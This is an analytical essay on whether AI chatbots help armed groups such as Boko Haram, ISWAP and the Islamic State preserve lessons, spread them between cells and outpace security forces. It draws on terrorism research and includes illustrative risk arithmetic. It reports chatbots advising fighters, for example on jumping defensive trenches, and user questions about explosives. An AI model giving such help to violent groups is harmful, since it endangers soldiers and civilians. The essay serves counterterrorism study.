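An assistant has no record of a group's last operation unless someone enters one. In the shipyard formula, an assistant that kept good records would raise λ, the share of knowledge that survives each month. If λ rose from 0.75 to 0.875, the stock of knowledge at steady output would double, from four months' worth to eight. Even a smaller gain could matter to a group just below the memory threshold that Yin and colleagues proposed.

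That calculation depends on the records being true. Michael Kenney warns that in organizations "experience is often dimly perceived", and that participants may not understand what happened or why. A fighter who saw only part of a failed attack can honestly report the wrong cause, and someone who fears punishment may lie about it. An assistant could compare several accounts and point out where they disagree, but a group that keeps its cells apart will rarely collect them in one place.

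An assistant can also make a bad report more persuasive. If it turns a frightened survivor's confused account into a clear summary, someone who reads the summary a year later may not be able to tell how unreliable the account was.

Some armed groups write honest reports, or try to. An Islamic State drone unit, for example, recorded evaluations of its training flights. But training is the easiest activity to report on, because instructors are present, nobody is shooting and a poor result does not disgrace anyone. No similar written reviews of the group's suicide attacks have surfaced, although it may have made some. Groups that already have territory, instructors and a habit of keeping records could therefore most easily supply an AI assistant with their own experience, but they also have the least trouble remembering without one.

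Even in companies, there is little evidence that AI can serve as an organization's memory. Juelich's interviewees described their AI units mainly as advisers. So far, there is some evidence that assistants can replace part of the general knowledge a group loses, but hardly any that they preserve the lessons it learned from its own experience.

### Would an AI unit outlast its members?

HSToday's account of Boko Haram suggests that the group's ability to use AI no longer depends on any one member. The opposite view is that an AI unit is just another small team of specialists whom the police can arrest.

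Both views can be right, depending on how the group loses people. Suppose each member of a five-person unit has an independent one-in-five chance of arrest in a given year. The chance of losing all five is about one in 3,000. But people who work in the same camp with the same laptops do not face independent risks. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a raid that captures the whole unit, the group has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything the unit knows.

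The Islamic State kept its workshop engineers away from the fighting, which protected them from the steady losses that suicide attacks and combat caused. This worked while the group held territory and failed when the front reached the workshops. Boko Haram's AI units also work behind the front line, so they should survive ordinary losses fairly well as long as the factions have a safe place to put them.

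A lost unit would probably be easier to replace than a lost team of engineers. The Islamic State's trainers taught dozens of people at once, which suggests that the basics of using a chatbot do not take years to learn, and a new unit could ask the same models the same general questions. But it would not know what the old unit had learned about the group, such as which commander's reports were unreliable or which answers had turned out badly, unless someone had written this down or passed it on. The publicly known interviews describe how the units worked, but none describes a faction that lost its unit and had to start again, which would test this directly.

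A unit also gives security forces a new target. If many commanders send it their questions, its members know more about the group's problems than almost anyone else, so arresting one of them could help the police more than arresting a commander.

### Written memory in enemy hands

Records that a group keeps to help its members may also help its enemies. The Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq, the Islamic State of Iraq, kept careful files on its personnel. In 2007 American troops captured nearly 700 records of foreign recruits near Sinjar, and researchers at West Point used them to work out where the recruits had come from. Another document from around that time showed that the group had more volunteers for suicide attacks than it could deploy. A rival or an intelligence service could learn from this that the group was short of logistics.

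Researchers have used the Islamic State's own files, held at George Washington University, to reconstruct much of its military organization, including the departments that managed supplies and production. CBS News reported that investigators in Mosul identified a supply chain through Turkey. The standards that kept products compatible across workshops also showed outsiders that a central authority was in charge.

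These archives are an imperfect guide to the group. Soldiers find some papers and miss others, members destroy the most sensitive ones, and several people select which ones to publish. The published papers tend to show the organization at its most orderly. The group may also have suffered less from losing these files than their volume suggests, because its enemies captured many of them after taking the territory.

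Digital records bring similar risks. Colonel Work told Clark that Iraqi soldiers shared the drones they shot down with the Americans, who used the electronics and fingerprints inside to trace the network behind the aircraft. In April 2025 Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old supporter of the Islamic State in Vienna. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot but did find ChatGPT logs containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives. He might never have written such thoughts in a notebook, but typing them to a chatbot created a record of them.

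Losing an AI archive could hurt a group more than losing paper files. Analysts may need months to translate and sort captured documents, whereas a well-organized AI archive would already be searchable, and whoever seized it could also question its assistant. Running the model on the group's own computer keeps the group's questions away from an AI company, but soldiers who capture the computer may still get what is on it.

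Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots may ease a dilemma for terrorists, in which the communication that makes a group efficient also exposes it. A supporter who asks a chatbot for advice does not have to contact another member. This advantage applies to general knowledge but disappears when the group wants the assistant to remember its own experience, because members then have to report what they did.

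### Advice that nobody can check

AI assistants sometimes give false answers as confidently as true ones. An armed group is most likely to turn to an assistant after it has lost its experts, when it is least able to catch a mistake. Sudan's relief volunteers had the same problem, but they could ask an engineer later, whereas asking outsiders may be dangerous for a clandestine cell.

Feedback does not always correct a chatbot's errors. A colleague will probably notice if an accountant's figures don't add up, but when an attack fails after a group has followed a chatbot's advice, the cause could be the advice, a misunderstanding, poor materials, nerves or the police. If the advice was at fault and the group blames something else, it will keep the bad advice. Once somebody has stored that advice as a lesson, later members may trust it more than a fresh answer because it appears to come from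 the group's own experience.

An Islamic State magazine gives a small example of weak checking. In June 2025 *Voice of Khorasan* told its readers that using AI was a personal religious duty for every Muslim. Its publishers soon withdrew this as a mistake but left the rest of the article in place. The article also promised that AI gives access to real knowledge "free from bias and manipulation". Broekaert and Clarke ran that passage through a program that detects machine-written text, which rated it 100 percent AI-generated. Such programs can be wrong, but if this result is right, a chatbot wrote the magazine's assurance that AI can be trusted. Nobody knows whether a chatbot had anything to do with the religious error.

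False advice may make an armed group less effective without making it less dangerous to others. Doctors in Iraq described many accidents in the Islamic State's workshops, where poorly trained people worked beside experts. In Northern Ireland, bombs made by the Provisional IRA's less expert brigades killed more civilians. A group that replaced its dead engineers with a chatbot whose advice it could not check might achieve its aims less often and still kill more bystanders.

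## How do lessons spread between cells and groups, and would AI speed that up?

Outsiders can rarely observe lessons passing between cells or groups, so researchers have studied their spread mainly through tactics that leave a public record. Suicide attacks are the best documented of these. A few groups in Lebanon adopted them in the early 1980s, and dozens of groups elsewhere followed over the next 25 years. Personal contact seems to have mattered more to that spread than written material, so a chatbot may not be able to substitute for it.

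### Teachers and students

In the mid-1990s al-Qaeda financed and trained other jihadist groups but mostly stayed behind the scenes. When Osama bin Laden decided that it should carry out a major attack itself, he sent some of his senior commanders to Hezbollah, a Shia movement whose theology he rejected, to study its 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Al-Qaeda used what they learned to bomb two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, takes this story from the 9/11 Commission and points out that al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members but still had to send people abroad to gain tacit knowledge.

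Horowitz distinguishes direct diffusion, in which members of two groups meet and train together, from indirect diffusion, in which a group hears what another has done and imitates it. Hamas learned indirectly when it imitated the Tamil Tigers' suicide vests after hearing reports of them. It also seems to have learned directly. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon, where they apparently trained with Hezbollah. Horowitz treats this case as tentative because there is little first-hand evidence.

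Groups also exchange ordinary skills. RAND's *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* examines 11 groups in the southern Philippines, the West Bank and Gaza, and southwest Colombia. In the Philippines, Jemaah Islamiyah taught local militants to make better bombs and got safe havens in return. In Colombia, the Provisional IRA trained the FARC guerrillas in mortars and urban warfare. The IRA reportedly received cash and the freedom to test its weapons in a zone the Colombian army had left. When RAND (2007) published the study, Brian Jackson, one of the researchers, said that mutual benefit usually drives these relationships more than shared beliefs do.

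RAND credits the training in the Philippines with helping to raise the number of attacks between 2003 and 2005. But Clauset and Gleditsch showed that more recruits can also lead to more attacks, so the increase is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The description of what each side traded is more useful. A group with no territory, money or skills to offer will struggle to find a teacher, whereas a chatbot subscription costs little and doesn't require anyone to hide a foreign bomb-maker.

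### Why older groups held back

Many groups heard about suicide attacks and never used them. Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory, in which an organization's ability to adopt a new method depends on how much the method costs and how much the organization has to change. Suicide attacks are cheap but require a great deal of change. A group has to recruit and train people for a different purpose, persuade them to die, and accept the loss of whatever they knew.

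Horowitz borrowed the second part of the theory from research on companies, which found that established firms are good at improving what they already do and bad at switching to methods that make their expertise less valuable. The Provisional IRA fits this well. It judged operations partly by whether its own members came home safely, which a suicide attack rules out, and its officers had built their standing on other methods.

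To test the theory, Horowitz analyzed 233 terrorist groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He measured a group's age from its founding to 2006. Among religious groups, the estimated chance of adopting suicide attacks was 50 to 60 percent for the youngest, 27 percent at age 15 and 15 percent at age 22. Each additional year cut the odds (the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting) by about a tenth. Among other groups, the chance was below 10 percent at every age, and age made no significant difference.

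Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute this in *The spread of military innovations* and again in *Authors' Response* (2015). They object that Horowitz did not measure age. His method would give ages of 23 and 1 to two groups that each lasted a single year, one formed in 1983 and the other in 2005, although neither had time to develop fixed habits. Also, 18 of the 41 adopters formed after September 11, 2001. Perhaps the attacks of that day and the wars that followed produced groups that already wanted to use the tactic, and their youth was irrelevant.

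The Gillis also argue that Horowitz assumed every group that did not adopt suicide attacks was unable to, when some may not have wanted to. They expected groups facing stronger armies to want suicide attacks more, and they measured an army's strength by its armored vehicles per hundred soldiers. Once they accounted for this, Horowitz's age variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis. Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as bases and police stations, so the number of tanks does little to explain why groups chose suicide attacks. His objection is reasonable, but it does not fix his measure of age.

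This dispute does less damage to Horowitz's evidence on links between groups, which is the part of his work that matters most for AI. Nearly every group that adopted suicide attacks had a direct or indirect link to one that already used them, and most of the links ran back to Hezbollah or al-Qaeda. In his analysis, groups with close ties to al-Qaeda had about six times the odds of adopting. Horowitz accepts that some groups may have sought out al-Qaeda because they had already decided to use the tactic, but he argues that if they still needed help, the method must have involved knowledge they couldn't get by reading. Even the Gillis suggest that groups active in later years had seen more suicide campaigns and may have imitated them, which is also diffusion.

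If the theory is right, AI assistants should spread among armed groups much more easily than suicide attacks did. They cost little, and a group can use them in its existing work without changing whom it recruits or how it fights. That would explain why even a group as old as Boko Haram adopted them so quickly. Experienced groups may be slower to accept AI agents that take over whole jobs, since the people who do those jobs would have reason to resist.

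### Allies at the center

Some allies are more useful to learn from than others. Horowitz and Potter (2014), in *Allying to Kill*, find that terrorist groups prefer to ally with the strongest partners they can reach, so a few well-connected groups form the core of the network and many others sit at the edge. Groups tied to the core become more capable of deadly attacks than groups with many less meaningful alliances. Kahn, in *License to Kill*, reached a similar result with different data and a method that allows for groups influencing one another. How deeply a group was embedded in the alliance network affected how many people it killed, while its number of allies made little difference.

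These findings suggest that access to a few experienced organizations matters more than hearing from many inexperienced ones, as one would expect if the valuable knowledge is tacit. They do not prove that allies make a group deadlier. Strong groups may choose strong partners, in which case some of the groups at the core would have been deadly anyway.

*Why Terrorist Groups Form International Alliances* lists infiltration, security breaches and extra attention from governments among the risks of having allies, and groups that survive by secrecy find it hard to trust one another. In *Honor Among Thieves*, Blair, Chenoweth and colleagues compiled data on relationships between militant groups from 1950 to 2016 and found that groups with a shared ideology, especially a shared religion, were more likely to keep up material cooperation when states cracked down. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022),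 in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, found that killing or capturing a group's leader can end its alliances, so alliances may also depend on a few people.

A group can use an AI assistant without any trust between leaders, and can keep using it after a leader dies. An assistant could therefore give a group at the edge of the network some of the explicit knowledge it would otherwise need from a powerful ally. But allies also provide weapons, money, a place to hide and experienced people. A chatbot replaces only part of what an ally provides, and probably the part that is easiest to get elsewhere.

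### What online manuals leave out

People also predicted that the internet would let terrorists train without camps or instructors. Kenney (2010) argues in *Beyond the Internet* that it mostly did not. Websites spread *techne* (abstract technical knowledge) well, along with religious and political ideas, but they are much worse at teaching *metis*, the skill that comes from practice. Kenney thinks this is one likely reason why al-Qaeda and similar groups had made so little use of the internet for training.

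Kenney's evidence comes mostly from fieldwork in 2007, described in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (Kenney 2008). He interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including police officers, intelligence officials, activists and militants. Several officials told him that bomb-making requires practice and that the significant British plots tended to involve someone who had trained abroad. He also spent most of a day going through online manuals with an explosives expert who advised the British and American governments. The expert called most of the material "the blind teaching the blind" and said that for every set of instructions that might work, four or five were rubbish.

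Kenney concludes from this that a beginner can't tell good instructions from bad ones, and that somebody who can tell them apart hardly needs the manual. He cautions that one expert's view of a few documents settles nothing, and notes that the bombers in Casablanca in 2003 and Cairo in 2005 reportedly worked from instructions they found online. Nobody knows whether they had practiced first.

Local knowledge is also hard to pass on. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a short article based on the same fieldwork, Kenney describes two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally intended them to be pilots. In California they struggled to rent an apartment, learn English and learn to fly. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived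 in Germany for years. By contrast, the doctors who attempted car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were well educated and lived in Britain, but had no practical experience with explosives and failed.

Siboni and Tsipsis (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations*, take the opposite view. They write that hidden websites and forums pass manuals between branches and cells, making specialized expertise widely accessible. They support this with a general survey of how terrorists use the internet, which is evidence that the manuals are available but not that readers acquired the skill. Kenney's interviews, though old, bear more directly on whether readers acquire the skill.

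Because an AI assistant can answer follow-up questions, it weakens part of Kenney's argument. It is also good at some of the tasks that defeated al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar, since millions of people ask chatbots for translation and advice on everyday life in a foreign country. Kenney's *metis* therefore covers two rather different things: familiarity with a place, which an AI assistant can partly supply, and manual skill and judgment under stress, which people get only by practicing.

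Lack of practice still limits learning, and practising attracts the police. Kenney reports that some camps avoided attention by letting trainees fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day, so the trainees went home without having repeated what they had learned. Better explanations might let a group learn more from each practice session, as Boko Haram's fighters may have done, but they do not make the sessions any harder to detect.

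### Why leaders keep cells apart

Groups could spread lessons faster by letting their members talk to one another more. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains why they don't. He treats terrorist groups as ordinary organizations with an unusual problem. Leaders have to delegate work to people who may want different things. A cell might steal money, choose targets that turn the public against the cause, or attack when the leaders want a truce.

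A company deals with such problems through reports, receipts and inspections. An armed group can do the same, but any report or inspector might lead the police to it. Leaders therefore have to choose between control and secrecy. Watching members closely exposes the group, while leaving them alone may lead to violence the leaders did not want. The choice is harder for leaders who distrust their members, because they are less able to leave them alone.

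According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro finds it reassuring for the public that secrecy usually prevents a group from operating effectively on a large scale. Al-Qaeda was an exception before 2001 because it could work in Afghanistan with a degree of security that terrorist groups no longer have.

Shapiro writes about control, but messages about lessons travel through the same channels. If each message between two cells had a one percent chance of leading the police to them, the chance that the police had not found them would fall to about one half after 69 messages (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). A group that wants to survive will therefore send only urgent messages, and a report on what a cell learned last month is usually not urgent.

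Mumford reports research by Raffaello Pantucci on 22 jihadist plots in the United Kingdom. As intelligence agencies improved their surveillance, al-Qaeda's leaders found it harder to communicate with local cells. The cells became more autonomous, large coordinated attacks became less likely, and the plotters' interest shifted from explosives toward knives and machetes. The cells gained some security but lost access to people who could teach them more difficult methods.

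### Advice without contact

AI might speed up diffusion because isolated cells like these can ask a chatbot instead of another member, which is the advantage Broekaert and Clarke describe. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write that AI guidance adapts to the user as a human adviser's would, while leaving him as hard to detect as someone working alone. They think it is likely to increase the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed.

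The same arithmetic gives an idea of how much this might help. A cell that sends 100 messages a year to the rest of its group, 40 of them to ask for advice, has a 37 percent chance of getting through the year if each message carries a one percent risk. If it asks a chatbot those 40 questions instead and nobody notices, the chance rises to 55 percent. But AI companies monitor their users, so the questions carry a risk too. The chance is 45 percent if each question carries half the risk of a message, and still 37 percent if it carries the same risk.

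These numbers leave out another advantage of AI chats. A message intercepted by police can expose the cells at both ends, whereas a chat exposes only the cell that typed it, unless it mentions others. So even at equal risk, the group as a whole loses less.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the benefit has to come from requests for advice, which an assistant can take over. Orders, money and reports still have to pass between people. An assistant therefore eases the part of Shapiro's dilemma that concerns knowledge, but not the part that concerns control. It may even make control harder, because cells that can get good advice elsewhere have less reason to stay in touch with headquarters and follow its orders.

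Leaders seem to be aware of this. In Nigeria they limited chatbots to a few trusted people, as one would expect from Shapiro's argument. This complicates the idea that AI frees isolated cells, because leaders often isolate the cells they trust least. Those cells would gain most from an assistant but are the least likely to get one from their leaders. They can still open an account on their own, and in a city their leaders may never find out.

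### Lessons that no model contains

A chatbot can pass on what is already widely known, but much of what cells need from one another is known to only one of them. Suppose one cell learns that the army has changed how it guards a certain road, and a second cell a day's walk away needs to know. A model trained months earlier on published text won't contain this information, and an assistant that can search the web will find it only if a journalist or the army has reported it. Otherwise, the first cell still has to send a message.

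General lessons also tend to stay true for years, while local ones go out of date quickly. An assistant therefore speeds up the spread of the knowledge that was easiest to get and least urgent, and does much less for scarce, urgent knowledge.

A central AI unit offers a partial way around this. If ten cells exchanged lessons directly, they would need 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If each dealt only with the unit, they would need ten, and no commander would need to know who had first reported a problem. This may be the most realistic way for AI to speed up the spread of lessons inside a group, although the people in the unit would do most of the work, and headquarters staffs did the same job long before chatbots. A raid on the unit would also expose all ten cells.

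The evidence suggests that lessons still spread between groups through people. Even skill with AI reached Boko Haram through visiting trainers, although anyone with an internet connection could have asked a chatbot how to use one. Kempkey and colleagues compare what AI offers with what fighters learn in a war zone, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and fit it into existing tactics. They conclude that the war zone provides something that openly available AI can't, and that "what has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge."

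Their main example is Mexico, where drone attacks by cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but those reports date from 2025, after the growth, so such training can't explain it. The fastest part of the rise also happened before ChatGPT existed. If a method spreads quickly among groups that have AI assistants, it might have spread just as quickly without them.

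Kempkey and colleagues are least sure whether AI could help separate groups coordinate. Proxy networks have taken decades of training, supplies and money to build, and AI might shorten that process. But they know of no case in which AI let groups cooperate in a way they couldn't before.

### Who can get online

All of this assumes that a cell has an internet connection. In Chad, where Boko Haram has also fought around Lake Chad, only about 13 percent of people used the internet in 2025. Internet use is nearly as low in some other places at war.

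A cell can be connected even in a country where few people use the internet, because one member is enough. If a cell of five drew its members at random from a population in which 13 percent use the internet, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them did (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). Real cells aren't random samples, and internet users cluster in towns, so a cell in a city will probably have several and a cell in the bush may have none. Even a member who has used the internet can't get online where there is no signal or the army has shut down the network.

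In cities, where nearly everyone has a phone, each cell can ask an AI assistant for advice without contacting the others. In remote areas with poor connections, a group has to keep the assistant in one place, as Boko Haram did, and send questions and answers back and forth. Those messages carry the same risk as any others, so the group loses most of the advantage of getting advice without contact. The insurgents with the most territory, and often the most fighters, are therefore the least able to use AI in the way that would most speed up the spread of lessons.

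A remote cell could use an open-weight model without an internet connection, but the model would have no information from the group's other cells unless someone delivered it.

### Would the same advice make cells alike?

If many cells put similar questions to the same few chatbots, they may get similar answers. The support workers and Procter & Gamble employees who had an assistant showed signs of this. Armed groups might converge in the same way, which would leave security forces with fewer methods to prepare for.

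Uniform advice makes the outcome more extreme for both the group and the police, but it doesn't make the group weaker on average. Suppose that ten cells each use a different method and that the police have a 30 percent chance of knowing how to stop any given one. On average the police will stop three cells, and it is almost impossible that they will stop all ten. If all ten cells have taken the same advice, the police will still stop three on average, but they will have a 30 percent chance of stopping all ten and a 70 percent chance of stopping none.

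Over time, uniformity probably favors the police, because whatever they learn from one arrest applies to every other cell, while a group with varied methods gives away only one at a time. A method that spreads quickly between cells, as the group hoped, also gives investigators more chances to see it.

There are reasons to doubt that AI advice will make cells' methods much more alike. Most groups already copy the same few proven methods, so there is little variety to lose. A cell that has only ever known one method may try others after talking to a chatbot. Different models give different answers, and the same model's answers depend on what the user says about local conditions. Even if methods did converge, police would still need to know who will attack, where and when, and shared advice on method doesn't reveal that.

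Similar methods could mislead investigators. When two attacks share an unusual technique, analysts tend to suspect that the attackers had the same teacher, and Horowitz's map of how suicide attacks spread relies partly on evidence of such links. If both attackers had merely asked the same chatbot, the police might spend months looking for a connection between their cells that didn't exist.

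## Does AI favor armed groups or security forces as each adapts to the other?

Police and soldiers can use chatbots too, and they have more money, more computers and far more records than the groups they fight. These advantages don't guarantee that they will gain more from AI, because in the adaptation race, where each side changes its methods in response to the other, the richer side has often been slower. AI can change the outcome only if it speeds up whatever was slowing a side down. The races over cocaine, roadside bombs and armed drones offer some evidence of what caused the delays.

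### Cocaine traffickers and the police

*From Pablo to Osama* (Kenney, 2006) describes the contest between Colombian traffickers and the police as "competitive adaptation". In the 1980s and 1990s, Colombia and the United States destroyed coca fields and laboratories, seized shipments, and killed or imprisoned the best-known traffickers, including Pablo Escobar. Yet the American government's estimate of Colombia's cocaine output, cited in Kenney's *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, rose from 35 tonnes in 1987 to 60 in 1992 and 165 in 1998. Output grew even as the police destroyed more coca, with 19,000 hectares destroyed in 1997 compared with 5,714 in the eight years from 1986 to 1993.

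About ten large organizations, each with one or two hundred full-time employees, had once supplied some 60 percent of the cocaine reaching the United States and Europe. By the end of the 1990s, hundreds of small groups had replaced them, many with only 10 to 15 members and a single job, such as processing or transport. Many members of these new groups had worked for the old organizations. Kenney concludes that the traffickers' knowledge had fragmented but not disappeared.

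In his book, Kenney explains why the small groups were harder to destroy. In what he calls a wheel network, a core group hires and supervises everyone else, so the police can do great damage by catching its leaders. Miguel Rodríguez-Orejuela of Cali supervised his business so closely that he reportedly chose where to hide cocaine in boxes of frozen vegetables. This required many phone calls, which American investigators recorded and used in court. In a chain network, independent groups deal directly with one another, so there is no central leader to arrest. But such a network recovers more slowly when the police break one of its links, and it has nobody to settle disputes.

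It is less clear how much of this was learning. If the police arrest the careless traffickers and miss the careful ones, those still operating will be more careful on average even if nobody has changed. Colombian output also rose because coca growing moved there from Peru and Bolivia in the 1990s, which had little to do with the skill of Colombian smugglers. Kenney's interviews do show that some traffickers deliberately drew lessons from experience and turned them into rules, though they seldom wrote the rules down.

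The police also learned, but Kenney thinks they fell into "competency traps". An agency that is good at raids and seizures gets better at them with practice, counts them as successes and does more of them, without asking whether they reduce the supply of drugs. Argyris and Schön would have called this single-loop learning.

Smuggling at sea has followed a similar pattern. The area that traffickers used to move drugs toward the United States grew from two million square miles in 1996 to seven million in 2017. Nicholas Magliocca and his colleagues built a computer model of smugglers and the agencies pursuing them. In the model, law enforcement efforts spread trafficking across Central America because smugglers moved to new routes when agencies blocked the old ones, according to the University of Alabama's *Research Shows Cocaine Trafficking Adapts to Law Enforcement Efforts*.

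The United States has since turned to killing suspected smugglers. Small Wars Journal reports that a strike on a boat in the eastern Pacific on June 21, 2026 killed two people and left six survivors in the ocean. Derek Maltz, a former acting head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, said the strikes show the world that the United States treats traffickers like terrorists. The strikes could send that message without reducing the amount of cocaine that arrives. AI might help the military find more boats, but that would not help much if sinking boats only moves the traffic elsewhere.

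### How groups respond to a new defense

Traffickers who change routes are using one of the standard responses to a new defense. In *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), RAND researchers examined how Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah, the Tamil Tigers and the Provisional IRA dealt with defensive technology, from surveillance cameras to blast walls. They found four kinds of response:

- A group can change how it operates. When security forces began to screen for people who looked like typical attackers, all four groups sent people who did not.
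- It can change its own technology, as the Provisionals did when they built new weapons.
- It can avoid the defense by striking somewhere with less protection.
- It can attack the defense itself. In 1992 the Provisionals badly damaged Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory with a very large bomb.

Many responses combined several of these. The mortar, for example, was a new technology that also let the Provisional IRA avoid the walls around a base.

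A defense that a group eventually beats still protects people in the meantime, a period the RAND researchers call the window of effectiveness. The window lasts longer if the group has to work out how to beat the defense by itself, and it can close almost at once if another group already has a method to share.

An AI assistant could therefore shorten the window by taking the place of that other group, but only when the answer works in more than one place. British law allowed the police in Northern Ireland to hold a suspect for seven days without charge, so the Provisionals trained their members to resist questioning for seven days. That training would have been much less useful in a country where the police could hold people for longer.

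Adapting to security measures also creates problems for armed groups. The Provisionals overcame stronger buildings with bigger bombs, which did more damage to the surrounding area and hurt people whose support they wanted. The Tamil Tigers decided against bigger bombs for this reason. Other countermeasures, such as checking cars and buildings for listening devices, added work to every operation. Brendan Hughes, a senior member of the Provisionals, said that technology had effectively brought the group "to a standstill". RAND's interviewees thought the burden was heaviest on the small, isolated cells in England, which had fewer people to share the work. A chatbot may suggest a countermeasure in seconds, but members still have to do the extra work each time.

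The RAND researchers relied on public information and interviews, and they acknowledge that governments may keep their most successful defenses secret. The public record therefore probably makes armed groups look better at beating defenses than they are.

### Roadside bombs and jammers

British forces in Northern Ireland learned to jam the radio signals that set off the Provisional IRA's bombs. At one point, the group's bombs stopped exploding, and it had no practical way to tell whether the cause was faulty parts, a bomber's mistake or British countermeasures. The group eventually solved the problem through slow, laborious trial and error.

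A chatbot would probably have listed jamming as a possible cause within seconds. That would have saved the group most of the time it spent thinking of explanations, but much less of the time it spent testing them.

American troops in Iraq went through a larger version of this race after the 2003 invasion. Insurgents set off bombs by radio, and the Americans bought jammers. Insurgents changed how they triggered the bombs, the Americans added armor to their vehicles, and insurgents built bombs that could pierce it. The Americans then bought much heavier vehicles called MRAPs ("mine-resistant, ambush-protected"), whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts from below.

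About 850 Americans died in Iraq, from all causes, in each of 2004 and 2005. About 820 died in 2006 and 900 in 2007, and deaths then fell to about 310 in 2008 and 150 in 2009. Bombs were the largest single cause. Deaths stayed roughly level from 2004 to 2007, even though the Americans were making each bomb less effective, because insurgents could plant so many.

It is unclear how much the new vehicles contributed to the fall in 2008, because they arrived in large numbers at about the same time as the troop surge, a ceasefire by a major Shia militia and an alliance between the Americans and Sunni tribes who had turned against al-Qaeda. The tribes may have mattered most, since they knew who was planting the bombs. Nearly everyone RAND interviewed for its study considered information from people more important than any technology.

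The Americans lost time in ordering the vehicles. Marine commanders in Iraq sent an urgent request for more than 1,000 of them in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007. Engineers already knew how to build such vehicles, which southern African armies had used for decades, so better technical advice from a chatbot would not have shortened the 27-month delay.

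### Drones in Mexico and around Lake Chad

Drones now let armed groups attack from above, as Mexican cartels increasingly do. OODA Loop's *Mexican Cartel Adaptation and Innovation* describes drones carrying explosives as part of a wider change that includes car bombs, attacks on mayors and journalists, new drugs and new markets abroad. A cartel that meets resistance in one business can put more effort into another, which an insurgency that wants a particular territory cannot easily do.

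In West Africa, jihadist groups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria have armed cheap commercial drones. In October 2025 Boko Haram attacked Nigerian troops with armed drones and rocket-propelled grenades and killed four soldiers, according to SaharaReporters (2025). At least 15 attackers reportedly died. Army engineers then cleared bombs from three places along the supply road, and the troops received ammunition and new tires for their damaged mine-resistant vehicles. These details come from the army and unnamed sources, and each side has reasons to misstate losses.

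The attack shows how a good defense can become less useful. A vehicle built to survive a bomb under the road has no special protection against one dropped from the air. The Nigerian army had to defend against both kinds of bomb and still needed engineers to clear the road.

An army can jam drones or shoot them down, but it has to equip every base that a group might attack. If it has 100 bases and can equip five a week, protecting them all will take 20 weeks, and until then the group can look for one that is still unprotected. An AI assistant can help the army choose which bases to equip first, but it can't produce the equipment.

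The wider war has been going badly for Nigeria. ISWAP overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025, according to *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025), which describes the army's response as largely reactive. ISWAP had chatbots by then, but it also had the Islamic State's money and advisers, so the lost bases do not show how much AI contributed.

The spread of drones doesn't prove much about AI either, since cartels adopted them before ChatGPT existed. Former Boko Haram members partly credited chatbots for the group's armed drones, but eNCA reports that the group was using recreational drones, which anybody can buy and learn to fly from videos.

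### Where the time goes

In each of these races, a group facing a new defense had to notice the change, diagnose the problem and devise a response, obtain what the response required, train people to use it, and spread the method to other units. Suppose this takes 60 days, as in the following invented example.

| Step | Days without AI | AI halves diagnosis | AI halves diagnosis and spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
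| Notice the change | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Diagnose and devise | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Obtain materials | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Train | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Spread to other units | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 55 | 50 |

If an assistant halves the time needed to diagnose the problem and devise an answer, the group saves five of the 60 days, or about 8 percent. If it also halves the time needed to spread the answer, the total saving is ten days, or about 17 percent. These gains are useful, but 35 of the 60 days go to obtaining materials and training, where an assistant helps least.

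Noticing a change also depends mostly on people, because a chatbot can't see that the army has moved a checkpoint. According to ISS Today's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, both Boko Haram factions have agents living among civilians as farmers, traders or artisans, and commanders send men into a community days before an attack to gather information.

The example assumes that the group's answer works the first time. If it fails, the group has to go back to the diagnosis, and an assistant could then matter much more. One attempt at diagnosing, obtaining and training takes 45 days (10 + 20 + 15). If half of all attempts work, the group will need two on average, and the whole cycle will take an average of 105 days (5 + 2 × 45 + 10). If an assistant saves no time but gives better advice, so that three attempts in four work, the group will need an average of 4/3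 attempts, and the average cycle will fall to 75 days (5 + 4/3 × 45 + 10).

Bad advice has the opposite effect. If a group trusts a chatbot's wrong explanations and only one attempt in three works, the cycle takes 150 days on average. The quality of the advice therefore matters far more than its speed. The Provisionals, whose bombs failed for reasons they couldn't identify, would have gained more from a correct diagnosis than from a fast one.

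### A trench in Nigeria

ISWAP fighters on motorcycles attacked a Nigerian military base, but a defensive trench stopped them. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that a former commander told Juelich they had seen motorcycles jump over obstacles in action films and asked a chatbot how to do the same. Fighters practiced, and a later assault reportedly got across the trenches. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in practice and only eight mastered the jump.

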